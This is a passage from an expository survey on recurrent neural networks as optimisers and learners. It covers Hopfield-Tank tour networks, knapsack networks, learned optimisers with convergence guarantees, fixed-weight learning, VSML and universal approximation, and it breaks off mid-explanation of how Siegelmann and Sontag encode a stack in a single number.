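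The units can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network can partly represent several tours at once. *A "Cellular Neuronal" Approach to Optimization Problems* (2009) attributes much of the method's success to this, because difficult choices between similar tours can be left until the end. It also notes that the network tends to settle on local optima as the number of cities grows.

*Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) reports that Hopfield and Tank's network found one of the two shortest of the 181,440 possible ten-city tours in about half of its trials. Hopfield and Tank also reported success with 30 cities. Three years later, Wilson and Pawley disputed these results. Their own ten-city runs produced a valid tour only 8% of the time, according to *Improving the Hopfield-Tank approach for the traveling salesman problem*. That 8% includes valid tours of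 any length, so the gap is even wider than the percentages suggest.

The energy function helps explain why the method is unreliable. It adds penalties for invalid tours to the tour's length, and the network can stop wherever the two balance. Heavier penalties make valid tours more likely but reduce the length's influence on the result.

Hertrich and Skutella (2020), in *Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks*, wrote an exact algorithm for the knapsack problem into a recurrent network. Each item has a size and a whole-number profit, and the goal is to choose the set of items with the highest total profit that fits into a knapsack of size 1.

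The algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, goes through the items one by one. For each profit level, it records the smallest total size that achieves at least that profit. Suppose the next item has a profit of 2 and a size of 0.6. The new entry for a profit of 5 is the smaller of the old entry and 0.6 plus the old entry for a profit of 3. After the last item, the answer is the highest profit whose entry is at most 1.

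The network's state is the list of entries, and its inputs are the profit and size of each item. ReLU can compute a minimum, because min(u, v) = v − ReLU(v − u). Looking up the right old entry is harder, because the connections between units are fixed but the entry needed depends on the item's profit. Hertrich and Skutella therefore connected each new entry to all the old entries it might need and added small circuits that switch off all but the right one. These circuits rely on the profits being whole numbers.

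This network always finds the highest possible profit, but its width grows with the square of the largest total profit it must handle. A 20-digit profit would make it too large to build. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no network of polynomial size can always find the optimum unless P = NP. A smaller network can guarantee a profit close to the highest possible by rounding the item profits. For n items and width w, the fraction of the highest possible profit it loses is at most a constant times n²/√w.

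Hertrich and Skutella show that their method extends to the travelling salesman problem. The standard exact algorithm of this kind stores an entry for each set of visited cities and each possible last city in that set, which is 2,304 entries for ten cities and 7.8 billion for 30. Hopfield and Tank's network needs only 900 units for 30 cities, but it does not guarantee even a valid tour.

### Convergence by construction

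All of these constructions work only if someone chooses the right weights. Chen and colleagues point out that a recurrent network with the gradient as an input can run gradient descent or Nesterov's method, but that with other weights it may not converge to the minimum. Even if each step brings any two candidate solutions closer together, the network may settle on a point other than the minimum. This is a serious problem if the weights come from training.

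Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, therefore designed an update that converges whatever the weights are:

x(t+1) = x(t) − η∇f(x(t)) + v(t)

Here η is the step size and ∇f is the gradient. A recurrent network produces the extra term v(t) and is designed so that the squares of v(t) over all steps have a finite sum. The paper proves that the gradient then approaches zero if f has a lower bound, its gradient does not change too quickly, and η is small enough.

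The proof compares how much f can rise and fall. Each gradient step lowers f by at least an amount proportional to the square of the gradient. The extra term can raise f by at most an amount proportional to its own square, so the total rise is finite. Since f also cannot fall without limit, the squares of the gradients have a finite sum, and the gradients approach zero.

Conversely, every algorithm whose moves and gradients fade this quickly can be written in the form above. The proof sets v(t) to the difference between the algorithm's move and the gradient step, so computing v(t) may be as hard as running the original algorithm. The guarantee is also limited, because a point with zero gradient may be a poor local minimum or not a minimum at all.

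Martin and colleagues proved a stronger result for optimisers whose distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Suppose the factor is 0.8, and the extra term starts at a size of at most 1 and shrinks at the same rate. A candidate that starts at a distance of 1 is then within 0.001 of the solution after 50 steps, whatever the extra term's direction. Nesterov's method can temporarily increase the distance, so the guarantee may allow extra terms only every few steps. An LSTM that the group trained for 30 steps, without requiring its extra terms to shrink, sometimes diverged in longer runs, even on the kind of problem it was trained on.

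In *Learning to accelerate Krasnosel'skii-Mann fixed-point iterations with guarantees*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) extended the approach to updates that never move two candidate solutions farther apart but need not bring them closer together. Other methods let a network propose any step but switch to a standard algorithm if the step looks too aggressive. *Deep FlexQP* (2025) reviews several such methods but still describes formal guarantees for learned optimisers as an open challenge.

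## Can a network learn while its weights stay fixed?

Training a neural network is an optimisation problem. The candidates are the possible settings of the weights, and the objective is the error on a set of examples. If a recurrent network could run a training algorithm in its state, it could keep learning new tasks after its own weights had stopped changing.

Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that a network can learn while its weights stay fixed. Their theorem covers most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time. For each of these networks, there is a recurrent network with constant weights that approximates both the original network and the algorithm that adjusts its weights, so it can learn whatever the original could. The fixed-weight network has to be recurrent, even if the original was not, because it needs somewhere to store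 what it has learned. Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, describe the theorem as an existence proof based on universal approximation, which gives no method for finding the weights.

Cotter and Conwell concluded that a system can learn without any change in its synapses, the connections whose strengths correspond to weights. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had already suggested in 1943 that loops of neurons could replace synapses that change, according to Irie and Gershman's *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025).

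### Converting one synapse

Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, illustrate the conversion with a network that has a single synapse. Suppose it is a linear neuron with input x, weight w and output wx. It learns by the delta rule, which compares the output with a target d after each example and changes the weight:

new w = w + 0.5 (d − wx) x

This is a gradient step on the error ½(d − wx)², with a step size of 0.5.

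The conversion starts by treating the new weight as a function of the old weight, the input, the output and the target. A network with constant weights can compute or approximate this function, as it can any other function of a few numbers. In this case the network only has to subtract the output from the target, multiply the difference by x, and halve the product.

A linear unit connected to itself with a weight of exactly 1 then stores the old weight in the state. The unit keeps its value from step to step, and the network adds each correction to it. Finally, a unit that multiplies x by the stored value replaces the original synapse.

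The constant weights in the result are 1 for the loop, −1 for the subtraction and 0.5 for the step size, plus some 1s that pass signals along. None of them depends on the task. In the table below, the targets follow d = 2x for four examples and then switch to d = −x.

| Example | Input x | Target d | Stored value w | Output wx | Error d − wx | New stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
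| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.563 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.563 | 1.563 | 0.438 | 1.781 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 1.781 | 1.781 | −2.781 | 0.391 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 0.391 | −0.391 | 1.391 | −0.305 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | −0.305 | −0.305 | −0.695 | −0.652 |

The stored value approaches 2, then moves towards −1. Each example multiplies the stored value's distance from the correct value by 1 − 0.5x². An input of 1 therefore halves the distance, while an input of 0.5 reduces it by only an eighth. An input above 2 would increase the distance, as too large a step size does in ordinary gradient descent.

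The example is also the smallest case of DeltaNet, with x as the key, d as the value and a single number as the state.

The table treats each example as one step. In a simple recurrent network, a signal takes a step to pass through each unit, so computing the output, the error and the correction takes several steps. Extra units have to hold x until the network uses it to compute the correction.

Younger and Redd used 13 neurons and 30 synapses to approximate a multiplying unit with ordinary ones. When they represented the signals as random pulses, they needed two neurons and five synapses. If one signal has a pulse in 60% of time slots and an independent one has a pulse in 50%, both have a pulse in about 30% of slots, the product of the two rates.

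Backpropagation, which computes gradients in networks with several layers, needs one more multiplication per synapse. The stored value multiplies both the signal on its way forward and the error on its way back to the previous layer. Both multiplying units can read the value from the same loop.

### Networks with backpropagation in their weights

Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, built four fixed-weight networks with multiplying units. Two encoded standard backpropagation in their weights. The other two used a more efficient rule based on gradient descent, which the group found by examining variations in the networks' layout. All four learned new functions from examples, including functions with true-or-false values and ones with continuous values. The resources the networks needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of synapses.

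Younger and Redd later tested such networks on optical hardware, where the darkness of each spot on a piece of film can serve as a weight. Light passes through the film almost instantly, but changing the weights requires a much slower device. A fixed-weight learner avoids this delay because learning changes only the light signals.

One fixed-weight network used 29 neurons and 100 synapses to implement backpropagation for a single synapse. It learned functions of the form s(Wx), where s is an S-shaped curve and W is any number from −4 to 4. This took 13 steps on average, similar to backpropagation with changing weights. Another network, with 33 neurons and 56 synapses, could learn any of the 14 functions of two true-or-false inputs that a single neuron can represent. It needed about 15 to 21 steps with the usual pulse length. The hardware performed only the multiplications by weights, and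 software did the rest.

Younger and Redd found the weights by dividing backpropagation into small tasks and training a small network for each, except for a few networks simple enough to design by hand. They then joined the networks manually, a process they call time-consuming and error-prone. Training therefore set the weights of most of the parts, but people chose the algorithm and how the parts fitted together.

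### Remembering what was learned

Most weights in the 1999 networks could vary somewhat without preventing learning, but the loops that stored what the networks had learned needed weights accurate to within 0.5%. With a loop weight of 0.995 instead of 1, a stored value of 2 falls to 1.21 after 100 steps without new examples.

Frequent examples largely correct this. If the one-neuron learner receives x = 1 and d = 2 at every step, the same faulty loop settles at 1.98. A network with inaccurate loops can therefore follow a task as long as someone keeps providing the answers, but it forgets the task soon after they stop. An LSTM has the right kind of linear loop built in. In 2001 Younger and colleagues gave this as one reason why LSTMs succeeded in their meta-training experiments where other recurrent networks failed.

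The earlier argument that small errors can be harmless applies to optimisers whose steps shrink old errors, so it does not cover a perfect storage loop, which preserves them.

Tyukin, Prokhorov and van Leeuwen (2007) met a related difficulty in a separate existence proof, in *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks*. They wanted a fixed-weight network to recognise a time-varying signal and estimate an unknown parameter in it. Their first design sweeps a guess back and forth through the parameter's possible values. The sweep slows as the predicted signal approaches the observed one and stops when the two agree within a tolerance.

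This works if the network follows the design exactly, but a network that only approximates it will have tiny errors, which could drastically change its long-run behaviour. Adding a small constant to the speed, so that the sweep never stops completely, makes the design tolerate small errors. The new design no longer stays at the right answer permanently, but it returns there periodically and remains close for a time that can be made as long as desired. The proof also requires the noise in the signal to be small enough.

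In *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to continue a new task after the teaching signal stopped. In one experiment, they trained only the output weights of a recurrent network, using sine waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20. The network received its own error as an input. It learned to output both the wave and a second signal, called the context, whose value depended on the period.

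The group then fixed all the weights and gave the network the error for a wave with a new period. The network matched the new wave within a few cycles. When they removed the error and held the context at its recent average, the network kept producing the wave. This worked for periods between those used in training and slightly beyond them. The context plays the same role as the storage loop here, but it only has to select one wave from a narrow family. The method also worked with more complex signals, including a simulated pendulum.

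### More weights than memory

A fixed-weight learner needs at least one number in its state for every weight of the network it imitates. A classifier that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes, with one weight from each pixel to each class, has 7,840 weights. A simple recurrent network with 7,840 units has room for these in its state, but it can have 7,840² connections between units, or about 61 million.

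A recurrent network with N units generally has about N² weights but holds only about N learned numbers in its activations. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, argue that this makes a general learning algorithm hard to meta-train, because the network has little memory for a new task and its many weights can encode solutions to the training tasks.

Hand-built networks largely avoid the problem because most of their possible connections are absent and the rest repeat the same few values for every synapse. The imbalance matters when training has to set all N² weights separately.

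Schmidhuber (1993), in *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables*, had already addressed this imbalance with networks that change a matrix of "fast weights" while they run. In the terms used here, the fast weights are part of the state, and the constant weights that control them are the network's weights. DeltaNet, a network of this kind, can change 10,000 stored numbers in one step using a key and a value of 100 numbers each. Irie and Gershman describe the change as a correction to a memory, in which the layer looks up the value stored under the key, removes it and writes the new one. Training cannot replace this update rule with a different one.

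### A tiny network in place of each weight

Kirsch and Schmidhuber's design, Variable Shared Meta Learning (VSML), lets training determine the learning rule. It replaces every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM. All the LSTMs have the same parameters, but each has its own state, which serves as the weight. They send messages forward, as neurons send their outputs, and backward, as backpropagation sends errors.

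Together they form one large recurrent network whose weight matrix consists mostly of zeros and repeated entries. In the main version for learning from scratch, about 2,400 shared parameters control about 257,200 state variables. A fully connected simple recurrent network with that many units would have 66 billion weights.

The learned optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues also used many copies of one LSTM, but an ordinary program gave each copy its gradient. In VSML, a program computes only the error at the output, and the LSTMs must together compute how each of them should change.

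*Architecture Generalization with MetaNCA* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which one shared rule updates every weight of a network using information from neighbouring weights and a hidden state for each weight.

#### Imitating backpropagation

In their first experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber trained the LSTMs to imitate backpropagation. They reserved two numbers in each LSTM's state for an ordinary weight and bias. The training targets were the output a normal network would compute from them, the changes backpropagation would make to them, and the error it would pass back. Some of these targets came from a normal network learning to classify MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits.

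After the parameters were fixed, the network learned to classify images by changing only its state. Without a hidden layer, it reached 90% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images that was not used to train the parameters. With a hidden layer of 32 units, it reached 87% and 76%.

Ordinary gradient descent still did better. A hidden layer should help with these images, so the lower accuracy suggests that the imitation was imperfect. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suspect that small errors built up across the layers, and that some states moved outside the range covered in the LSTMs' training.

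The network also relied on an outside program, which stored the signals from the forward pass and supplied them again for the backward pass. The program averaged the stored weights over batches of 64 images and kept the states within fixed limits.

Training, rather than hand-coding, produced the weights that implement this version of backpropagation, and it used backpropagation's own results as targets at every step. The experiment shows that training can copy a known learning algorithm into a recurrent network, but not whether training would arrive at backpropagation if it rewarded only good learning.

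#### Learning an algorithm from scratch

The second experiment did reward only good learning. Each trial began with random states and presented 500 MNIST images one at a time. The network predicted each label and then received its error. To minimise the total prediction loss over all 500 images, Kirsch and Schmidhuber used an evolution strategy, which tries many random variations of the parameters and moves towards those that perform better. It ran for 10,000 rounds with 1,024 variations in each.

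The resulting algorithm learned MNIST faster than gradient descent on one image at a time. It also learned Fashion-MNIST, although its accuracy there levelled off slightly lower. An ordinary LSTM trained in the same way did well on MNIST, but its learning ability did not transfer to Fashion-MNIST. That LSTM had more than 100,000 weights but only 16 units, so it had very little memory for a new task. The comparison therefore supports the argument about memory more than it shows a general weakness of LSTMs.

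When meta-trained on several datasets, VSML could also learn tasks unlike any of them, such as deciding whether the sum of a set of random numbers was positive or negative. In separate tests, changing the image size, the number of classes or the order of the pixels had little effect on performance.

The algorithm that emerged behaves differently from gradient descent. Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed it two examples of each digit, one right after the other. After a wrong first guess, it almost always gave the right answer the second time, with high confidence. Gradient descent learned much more slowly from the same 20 images, even when they tried other step sizes or several steps per image. Such quick association helps when there are few examples, and the objective rewarded it by counting errors from the first image onwards.

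The advantage disappeared in longer runs. In a test with 12,000 images, gradient descent eventually overtook VSML, which had been meta-trained on runs of at most 500 images. Gradient descent on large batches also reached a higher final accuracy.

VSML's generality was a disadvantage on narrower tasks too. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks, and ordinary LSTMs did well while VSML learned more slowly. VSML also takes a lot of computation to run, because each tiny LSTM uses roughly 2,400 parameters at every update, where an ordinary network would multiply by a single weight.

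## What does the universal approximation theorem guarantee?

Cotter and Conwell's proof that fixed-weight networks can learn relies on universal approximation, and so do many broader claims about what neural networks can do. The best-known theorem concerns networks without recurrence. Such a network takes a list of numbers x, computes N hidden units from it, and outputs a weighted sum of their values:

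G(x) = a₁ s(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N s(w_N·x + b_N)

Here each w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, and s is a function that approaches 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right. A simple recurrent network includes this one as a special case: it takes a single step from a state of zeros and outputs a weighted sum of its new state. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the following for every continuous s of this kind:

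For every continuous function f on the unit cube and every error e above 0, there is a number N and a setting of the weights for which G(x) is within e of f(x) at every point of the cube.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, extended the result to any compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs, and to non-decreasing functions s that may contain jumps. Hornik (1991) showed that any continuous, bounded, non-constant s works. ReLU also works, although it is unbounded. Among continuous functions, only polynomials fail. For example, if s is a polynomial of degree 3, G is a polynomial of degree at most 3, however many units it has.

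The theorem guarantees a network for a given function and a given allowed error, so a new function or a smaller error may need a new network. For example, four straight segments made from ReLUs can stay within 0.008 of x² between 0 and 1, and forty segments can stay within 0.00008. No fixed number of segments can meet every allowed error, however small.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Cybenko wrote that he had "focused only on existence" and suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues left open how the number of units must grow with the number of inputs.

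The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the weights. Cybenko's proof assumes that there is a continuous function these networks cannot approximate arbitrarily well and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't construct a network. Other proofs construct one, but they require complete knowledge of f, whereas training has only examples. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. This is correct, but those three causes cover most of the ways an application can fail.

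The theorem guarantees nothing about the network's output outside the chosen set of inputs. If s is bounded, G is bounded too, so it cannot approximate even f(x) = x on the whole number line. The guarantee therefore no longer applies if an optimiser's candidate leaves the set, perhaps because the step size is too large.

### How large the network must be

The functions of limited steepness discussed earlier show how quickly the required network size can grow. If we divide the d-dimensional cube into (L/2e)^d small cubes, as before, we can construct functions that, in each small cube, either rise from 0 at the walls to e at the centre or fall to −e. Any two different functions of this kind differ by 2e at some centre, so no single network can approximate both with an error smaller than e.

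With L = 2, e = 0.01 and ten inputs, there are 10²⁰ small cubes and therefore 2^(10²⁰) functions. If each weight takes 32 bits, a design with K weights can produce at most 2^(32K) different networks, so it needs at least 3 × 10¹⁸ weights to cover all the functions. With half that many weights, it could cover only a vanishing fraction of them.

In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Barron (1993) found a large class of functions that avoid this growth. If a function is written as a mixture of waves, let C be the sum of each wave's size times its frequency. If C is finite, then for every n some network with n hidden units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/n over a ball of radius r. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula. For cos(3x₁), C is 3, so 3,600 units are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01 over a ball of radius 1, whether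 there is one input or a thousand.

However, C can itself grow quickly with the number of inputs, and Barron's result helps little with functions as finely detailed as the ones above. The bound also limits the average error, not the largest. This matters for an optimiser because it takes most of its steps in a small region near the minimum, where the network could be far off even if its average error over the whole ball is small. Barron's bound holds for any weighting of the inputs, so one could give that region more weight, but the states the network visits depend on the network itself.

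The required size also depends on the network's design. *Expressive Power of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khrulkov, Novikov and Oseledets, 2017) compares networks that process a sequence item by item with shallow ones that process it all at once. Both kinds multiply signals together. In one example, the input is 20 lists of ten numbers, and the task is to pair up the lists, take the dot product of each pair, and multiply the ten results. A sequential network of width 10 can do this, while the shallow one needs a width of 10¹⁰.

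Researchers have proved that almost every sequential network of one type requires an exponentially wider shallow network to match it exactly. The proof lets the weights differ from step to step, whereas recurrent networks reuse the same weights. For networks that reuse weights, the researchers had only a conjecture supported by numerical checks. When they trained sequential and shallow networks on a set of small photographs, the sequential design's advantage was much smaller than exponential.

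### Approximating the solution directly

One way to get an optimiser from the theorem is to let x describe a problem and f(x) be its solution. This works if the solution changes continuously with the problem, as it does, for example, when the objective is continuous, the candidates form a compact set, and every problem has exactly one best candidate. The network may have to be huge, since the least-squares problems mentioned earlier have 110 inputs. It also need not resemble an optimisation algorithm, because the theorem concerns only its answers.

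If a problem can have several best candidates, the solution may jump as the input changes. Suppose the task is to minimise px over all x from −1 to 1, where p is the input. The solution is +1 when p is negative and −1 when p is positive. At p = 0, every x is equally good.

A continuous network outputs some number c at p = 0. Slightly to the left of 0 its output is still close to c, but the right answer is +1. Slightly to the right, the right answer is −1. No number is less than 1 away from both, so the network's error gets as close to 1 as we like, or exceeds it, somewhere near p = 0. Extra units do not help. The minimum value, on the other hand, is −|p|, which two ReLUs compute exactly:

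−|p| = −ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p)

The minimum value of the objective is therefore easy to find here, but no continuous network can accurately locate a minimiser for every p.

Cybenko proved a weaker guarantee for functions that sort inputs into finitely many classes, as this solution does. Some network is within e of the right value everywhere except on a set of inputs whose total volume can be as small as desired. For this problem, two ReLUs are enough:

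x = 1 − ReLU(100p + 1) + ReLU(100p − 1)

This gives the exact solution unless p is between −0.01 and 0.01. Within that range, the error in x has little effect on px, because px hardly depends on x when p is close to 0. The network's value of px is never more than 0.0025 above the minimum, so someone who only needs a low value of the objective can ignore the jump.

That is not true of every problem. The objective (x² − 1)² + px, where p is again between −1 and 1, has two valleys, near x = −1 and x = 1, with a ridge between them. The lower valley is on the right when p is negative and on the left when p is positive. If a continuous network's output is on the correct side at both p = −1 and p = 1, it must pass through x = 0 for some p in between. The objective is 1 there, but its minimum is at most −|p|, so the network misses the minimum by at least 1. If the output is on the wrong side at either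 end, the network also misses by at least 1. Adding more units therefore can't bring the worst-case error below 1.

### Approximating one step and repeating it

The theorem can also supply a network that approximates a single update of an existing optimiser. For gradient descent on a smooth objective, this update is continuous even if the final solution jumps. Schäfer and Zimmermann (2006), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators*, show how to turn the result into a recurrent network. Suppose the approximation of one update is

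G(z) = V s(Wz + b)

where z is everything the optimiser carries from step to step. Repeating G means multiplying by V, then multiplying by W, adding b and applying s. The two matrices can merge into one, which gives the usual recurrent form:

h(t+1) = s(WV h(t) + b)

The recurrent network's state h contains the values of G's hidden units, and multiplying h by V recovers z. The state may therefore need many more numbers than the optimiser itself stores.

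Small errors in each update are harmless if the optimiser's steps shrink old ones, as the earlier contraction bound shows. Suppose instead that each step can expand differences by a factor of 1.1 and that the approximation adds an error of at most d:

distance(t+1) ≤ 1.1 × distance(t) + d

After T steps the distance can be as large as 10d(1.1^T − 1). With d = 10⁻⁶ and T = 200, this bound is about 1,900. Keeping the final distance below 0.01 would require d to be about 5 × 10⁻¹² for 200 steps and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for 400 steps. Longer runs may therefore need a larger, more accurate network.

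Gradient descent can amplify small differences near a ridge. On the objective with two valleys, with p = 0 and a step size of 0.025, it multiplies small distances from x = 0 by 1.1 at each step. An exact run that starts at 0 stays there, but a network that adds an error of 10⁻⁶ in the same direction at each step drifts more than 0.1 away in 100 steps and then moves into a valley. The error stops growing at about 1 because the network settles there. The figure of 1,900 is a worst case for systems that keep amplifying differences.

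Schäfer and Zimmermann limit their theorem to a finite number of steps for this reason. They consider systems with the following form, where u(t) is an outside input and y(t) is the output:

z(t+1) = g(z(t), u(t))

y(t) = h(z(t))

They conclude that for any such system, any number of steps T and any error tolerance, some recurrent network stays within that tolerance for all T steps. Because T is finite, they can choose a single-step error small enough to keep the whole run within the tolerance. They state the theorem for functions g that may contain jumps, but their proof assumes that a continuous network can approximate g closely at every point. This assumption can fail at a jump, as the minimisation of px shows, so the proof is sound only for continuous g.

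Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, proved a similar result for recurrent networks whose state changes continuously in time. Their theorem covers smooth systems, including gradient flow, which is what gradient descent becomes as its steps get smaller and smaller. Suppose that the network's speed of change differs from the true speed by at most ε, and that the true speed changes by at most L times the distance between two points. If both start at the same point, they are at most this far apart after time t:

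(ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

This also grows exponentially, so Funahashi and Nakamura fix the length of the run before they choose the network. The same network then works for every starting point in a compact set, provided the true path stays in that set. The starting point can include numbers that describe the problem, such as p, if they stay constant during the run. One network can therefore follow gradient flow on a family of objectives, but only for the chosen time and to the chosen accuracy.

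### One network for every error

In all these results, a smaller error may require a different network. Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions*, proved that for a function of one variable, a single recurrent network can be enough if it runs for longer. Their theorem changes the order of the terms:

For every continuous function f on [−1, 1], there is a ReLU recurrent network whose output converges to f(x) as it runs for more steps. For any error e above 0, the same number of steps is enough to bring the output within e of f(x), and keep it there, for every x.

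The network receives x at the first step and nothing afterwards. It has at most 5,320 state units, whatever the function f is. None of its weights exceeds 5(1 + M), where M is the largest absolute value of f. In earlier work on polynomials, the number of units grew with the degree.

So few units can be enough for every continuous function because the weights are real numbers with unlimited digits. If each weight had 32 bits, there would be only finitely many networks of this size, and each could converge to at most one function. The digits of the weights must therefore hold the information about f.

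#### How the construction works

A recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine, but to use this to compute the digits of f(x), it would first have to extract the digits of x. A ReLU network cannot do this for every x in a fixed number of steps, because its output after those steps is continuous in x, while digits jump as x changes.

Abadie and colleagues avoid this by dividing the state into two parts. One part simulates a Turing machine that does not receive x as input. The other part holds x as an ordinary number and applies weighted sums and ReLUs to it under the machine's control. The network computes polynomials that approximate f more and more closely, so its output converges to f. This is possible because polynomials can approximate any continuous function on [−1, 1] as closely as desired.

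#### How long it takes

For a polynomial of degree N, the error eventually halves every 72(N + 1) steps, which is every 216 steps for x². For x², the error is guaranteed to be below 10⁻⁷ from step 5,400 onwards, and each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 720 steps.

Other functions take longer, depending on how smooth they are. For these, Abadie and colleagues use a version of the network with up to 6,700 units. They also prove how small the error can be for the hardest function in each class, given fixed limits on the number of units and the size of the weights. The table leaves out constant factors, and c and C stand for positive constants.

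| Functions on [−1, 1] | Guaranteed error after t steps | Best possible for the hardest function |
|---|---|---|
| Limited steepness | (log t)²/t | 1/t |
| Limited steepness, for the function and its derivative | (log t)³/t² | 1/t² |
| nth derivative at most n! for every n | e^(−c√t) | e^(−C√t) |

For a recurrent network with fixed limits on its size and weights, the logarithm of the number of noticeably different functions it can produce in t steps grows in proportion to t. To approximate every function limited only in steepness to within an error e, the network must produce a number of different functions whose logarithm grows in proportion to 1/e. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes at least about ten times as many steps in the worst case.

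The example of x² shows more directly that no fixed running time is enough. The graph of a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces. Each step can multiply the number of pieces by at most m + 1, where m is the number of units, so k steps produce at most (m + 1)^k pieces. A straight piece of width w differs from x² by at least w²/8 somewhere, so staying within e of x² on [−1, 1] requires at least 1/√(2e) pieces. This number grows without limit as e approaches 0, so k must grow too.

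This argument alone does not rule out a much faster network than the one Abadie and colleagues constructed. For a network with 5,320 units, the argument would allow more than seven extra digits of accuracy per step, whereas the constructed network gains one digit every 720 steps. In both cases, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of digits.

#### What the theorem means for optimisers

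Like many optimisers, these networks repeat a fixed rule and get closer to the answer the longer they run. But each network is built for one function f, which its weights describe, and it calculates values of f without searching. The theorem also covers only single-number inputs.

For the problem of minimising px over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the theorem covers the minimum value, −|p|, but not the solution, which jumps at p = 0. No ReLU recurrent network can approximate that solution with an error that shrinks to zero for all p at once. Projected gradient descent still solves each separate problem with p ≠ 0. Starting from x = 0 with a step size of 0.2, it reaches the solution after 5 steps for p = 1, 500 steps for p = 0.01 and 50,000 steps for p = 0.0001. After any given number of steps, it still hasn't reached the solution for nonzero values of p close enough to 0.

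### Universal learners

The theorem also applies to learning if the function's input is a training set and a new example, and its output is the prediction for that example. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, call a model a universal learning procedure approximator if it can approximate any such function. A recurrent network that is a universal approximator qualifies if it receives the training examples and then the new one. This result concerns only a learning algorithm's predictions, whereas Cotter and Conwell's theorem converts the algorithm's steps.

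Finn and Levine proved a similar result for a much more restricted design, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). In MAML, meta-training sets only the starting weights of a network, and ordinary gradient descent then adapts them to each new task. They showed that a sufficiently deep ReLU network with well-chosen starting weights can, after a single gradient step, approximate any learning procedure that does not depend on the order of its training examples.

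The inputs and outputs must again lie in compact sets, and the gradient of the loss must determine the correct label. Squared error meets this condition because its gradient is proportional to the difference between the prediction and the label. Absolute error does not, because its gradient gives only the sign of that difference.

The proof for one training example uses the gradient step to store the example's label in the network's weights. It also divides the possible pairs of training input and new input into many small cells. When the new input arrives, the network combines the label with the number of the cell containing the two inputs, and the final layers output whatever prediction the chosen procedure would make in that case. Finn and Levine call this proof "simple though inefficient". The construction is close to a lookup table, and it works even if the gradient points in a direction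 that makes the predictions worse. A network can therefore be universal in this sense and use gradient descent without learning by reducing its error.

In Finn and Levine's experiments, learners that were equally universal did not perform equally well. In one test, the models had to learn a sine curve from five points, and in another they had to recognise a handwritten character from one example. On tasks unlike those in meta-training, MAML did better than two learners that Finn and Levine class as recurrent. On the characters, a MAML network meta-trained with five gradient steps could take 100 steps without losing accuracy on new examples.

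## How can a recurrent network simulate any computer program?

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks can run every computer program exactly, with weights that are ordinary fractions and a number of units that stays fixed throughout the run. This is harder than matching a chosen function or a chosen number of steps, which is what universal approximation theorems cover, because a program's running time and memory use may not be known in advance.

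Their networks have the usual form, with a clamp as the function s. The clamp turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves everything in between unchanged. Two ReLUs make a clamp, since clamp(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so ReLU networks can do the same with twice as many units.

### From a tape to two stacks

A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, has a tape of symbols that can grow without limit, a head positioned over one of the symbols, and a controller with a finite number of states. At each step, the controller looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any Turing machine as part of its input and imitates that machine, much as a computer runs software.

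The controller is easy to build from neurons. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in the 1940s how to make logic gates from units that output only 0 or 1, and logic gates can implement any finite controller. But a fixed number of such units has only finitely many combined states, so they cannot store a tape of unlimited length. In 1987 Jordan Pollack stored the tape in units with continuous values instead. The network had to multiply signals, and Pollack conjectured that every universal network of fixed size would have to.

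Siegelmann and Sontag disproved this. They first replaced the tape with two stacks. A stack is a list that changes only at the top, where a push adds a symbol and a pop removes one. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the head, with the nearest on top. The other holds the symbol under the head and everything to its right. Moving the head one place to the right then means popping a symbol from the right-hand stack and pushing it onto the left-hand one. The stacks contain only 0s and 1s, which can encode any other alphabet.

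### A stack in a single number

Each stack becomes a single number q, written in base 4. A 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top symbol comes first after the point. An empty stack is q = 0. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is therefore 0.31 in base 4:

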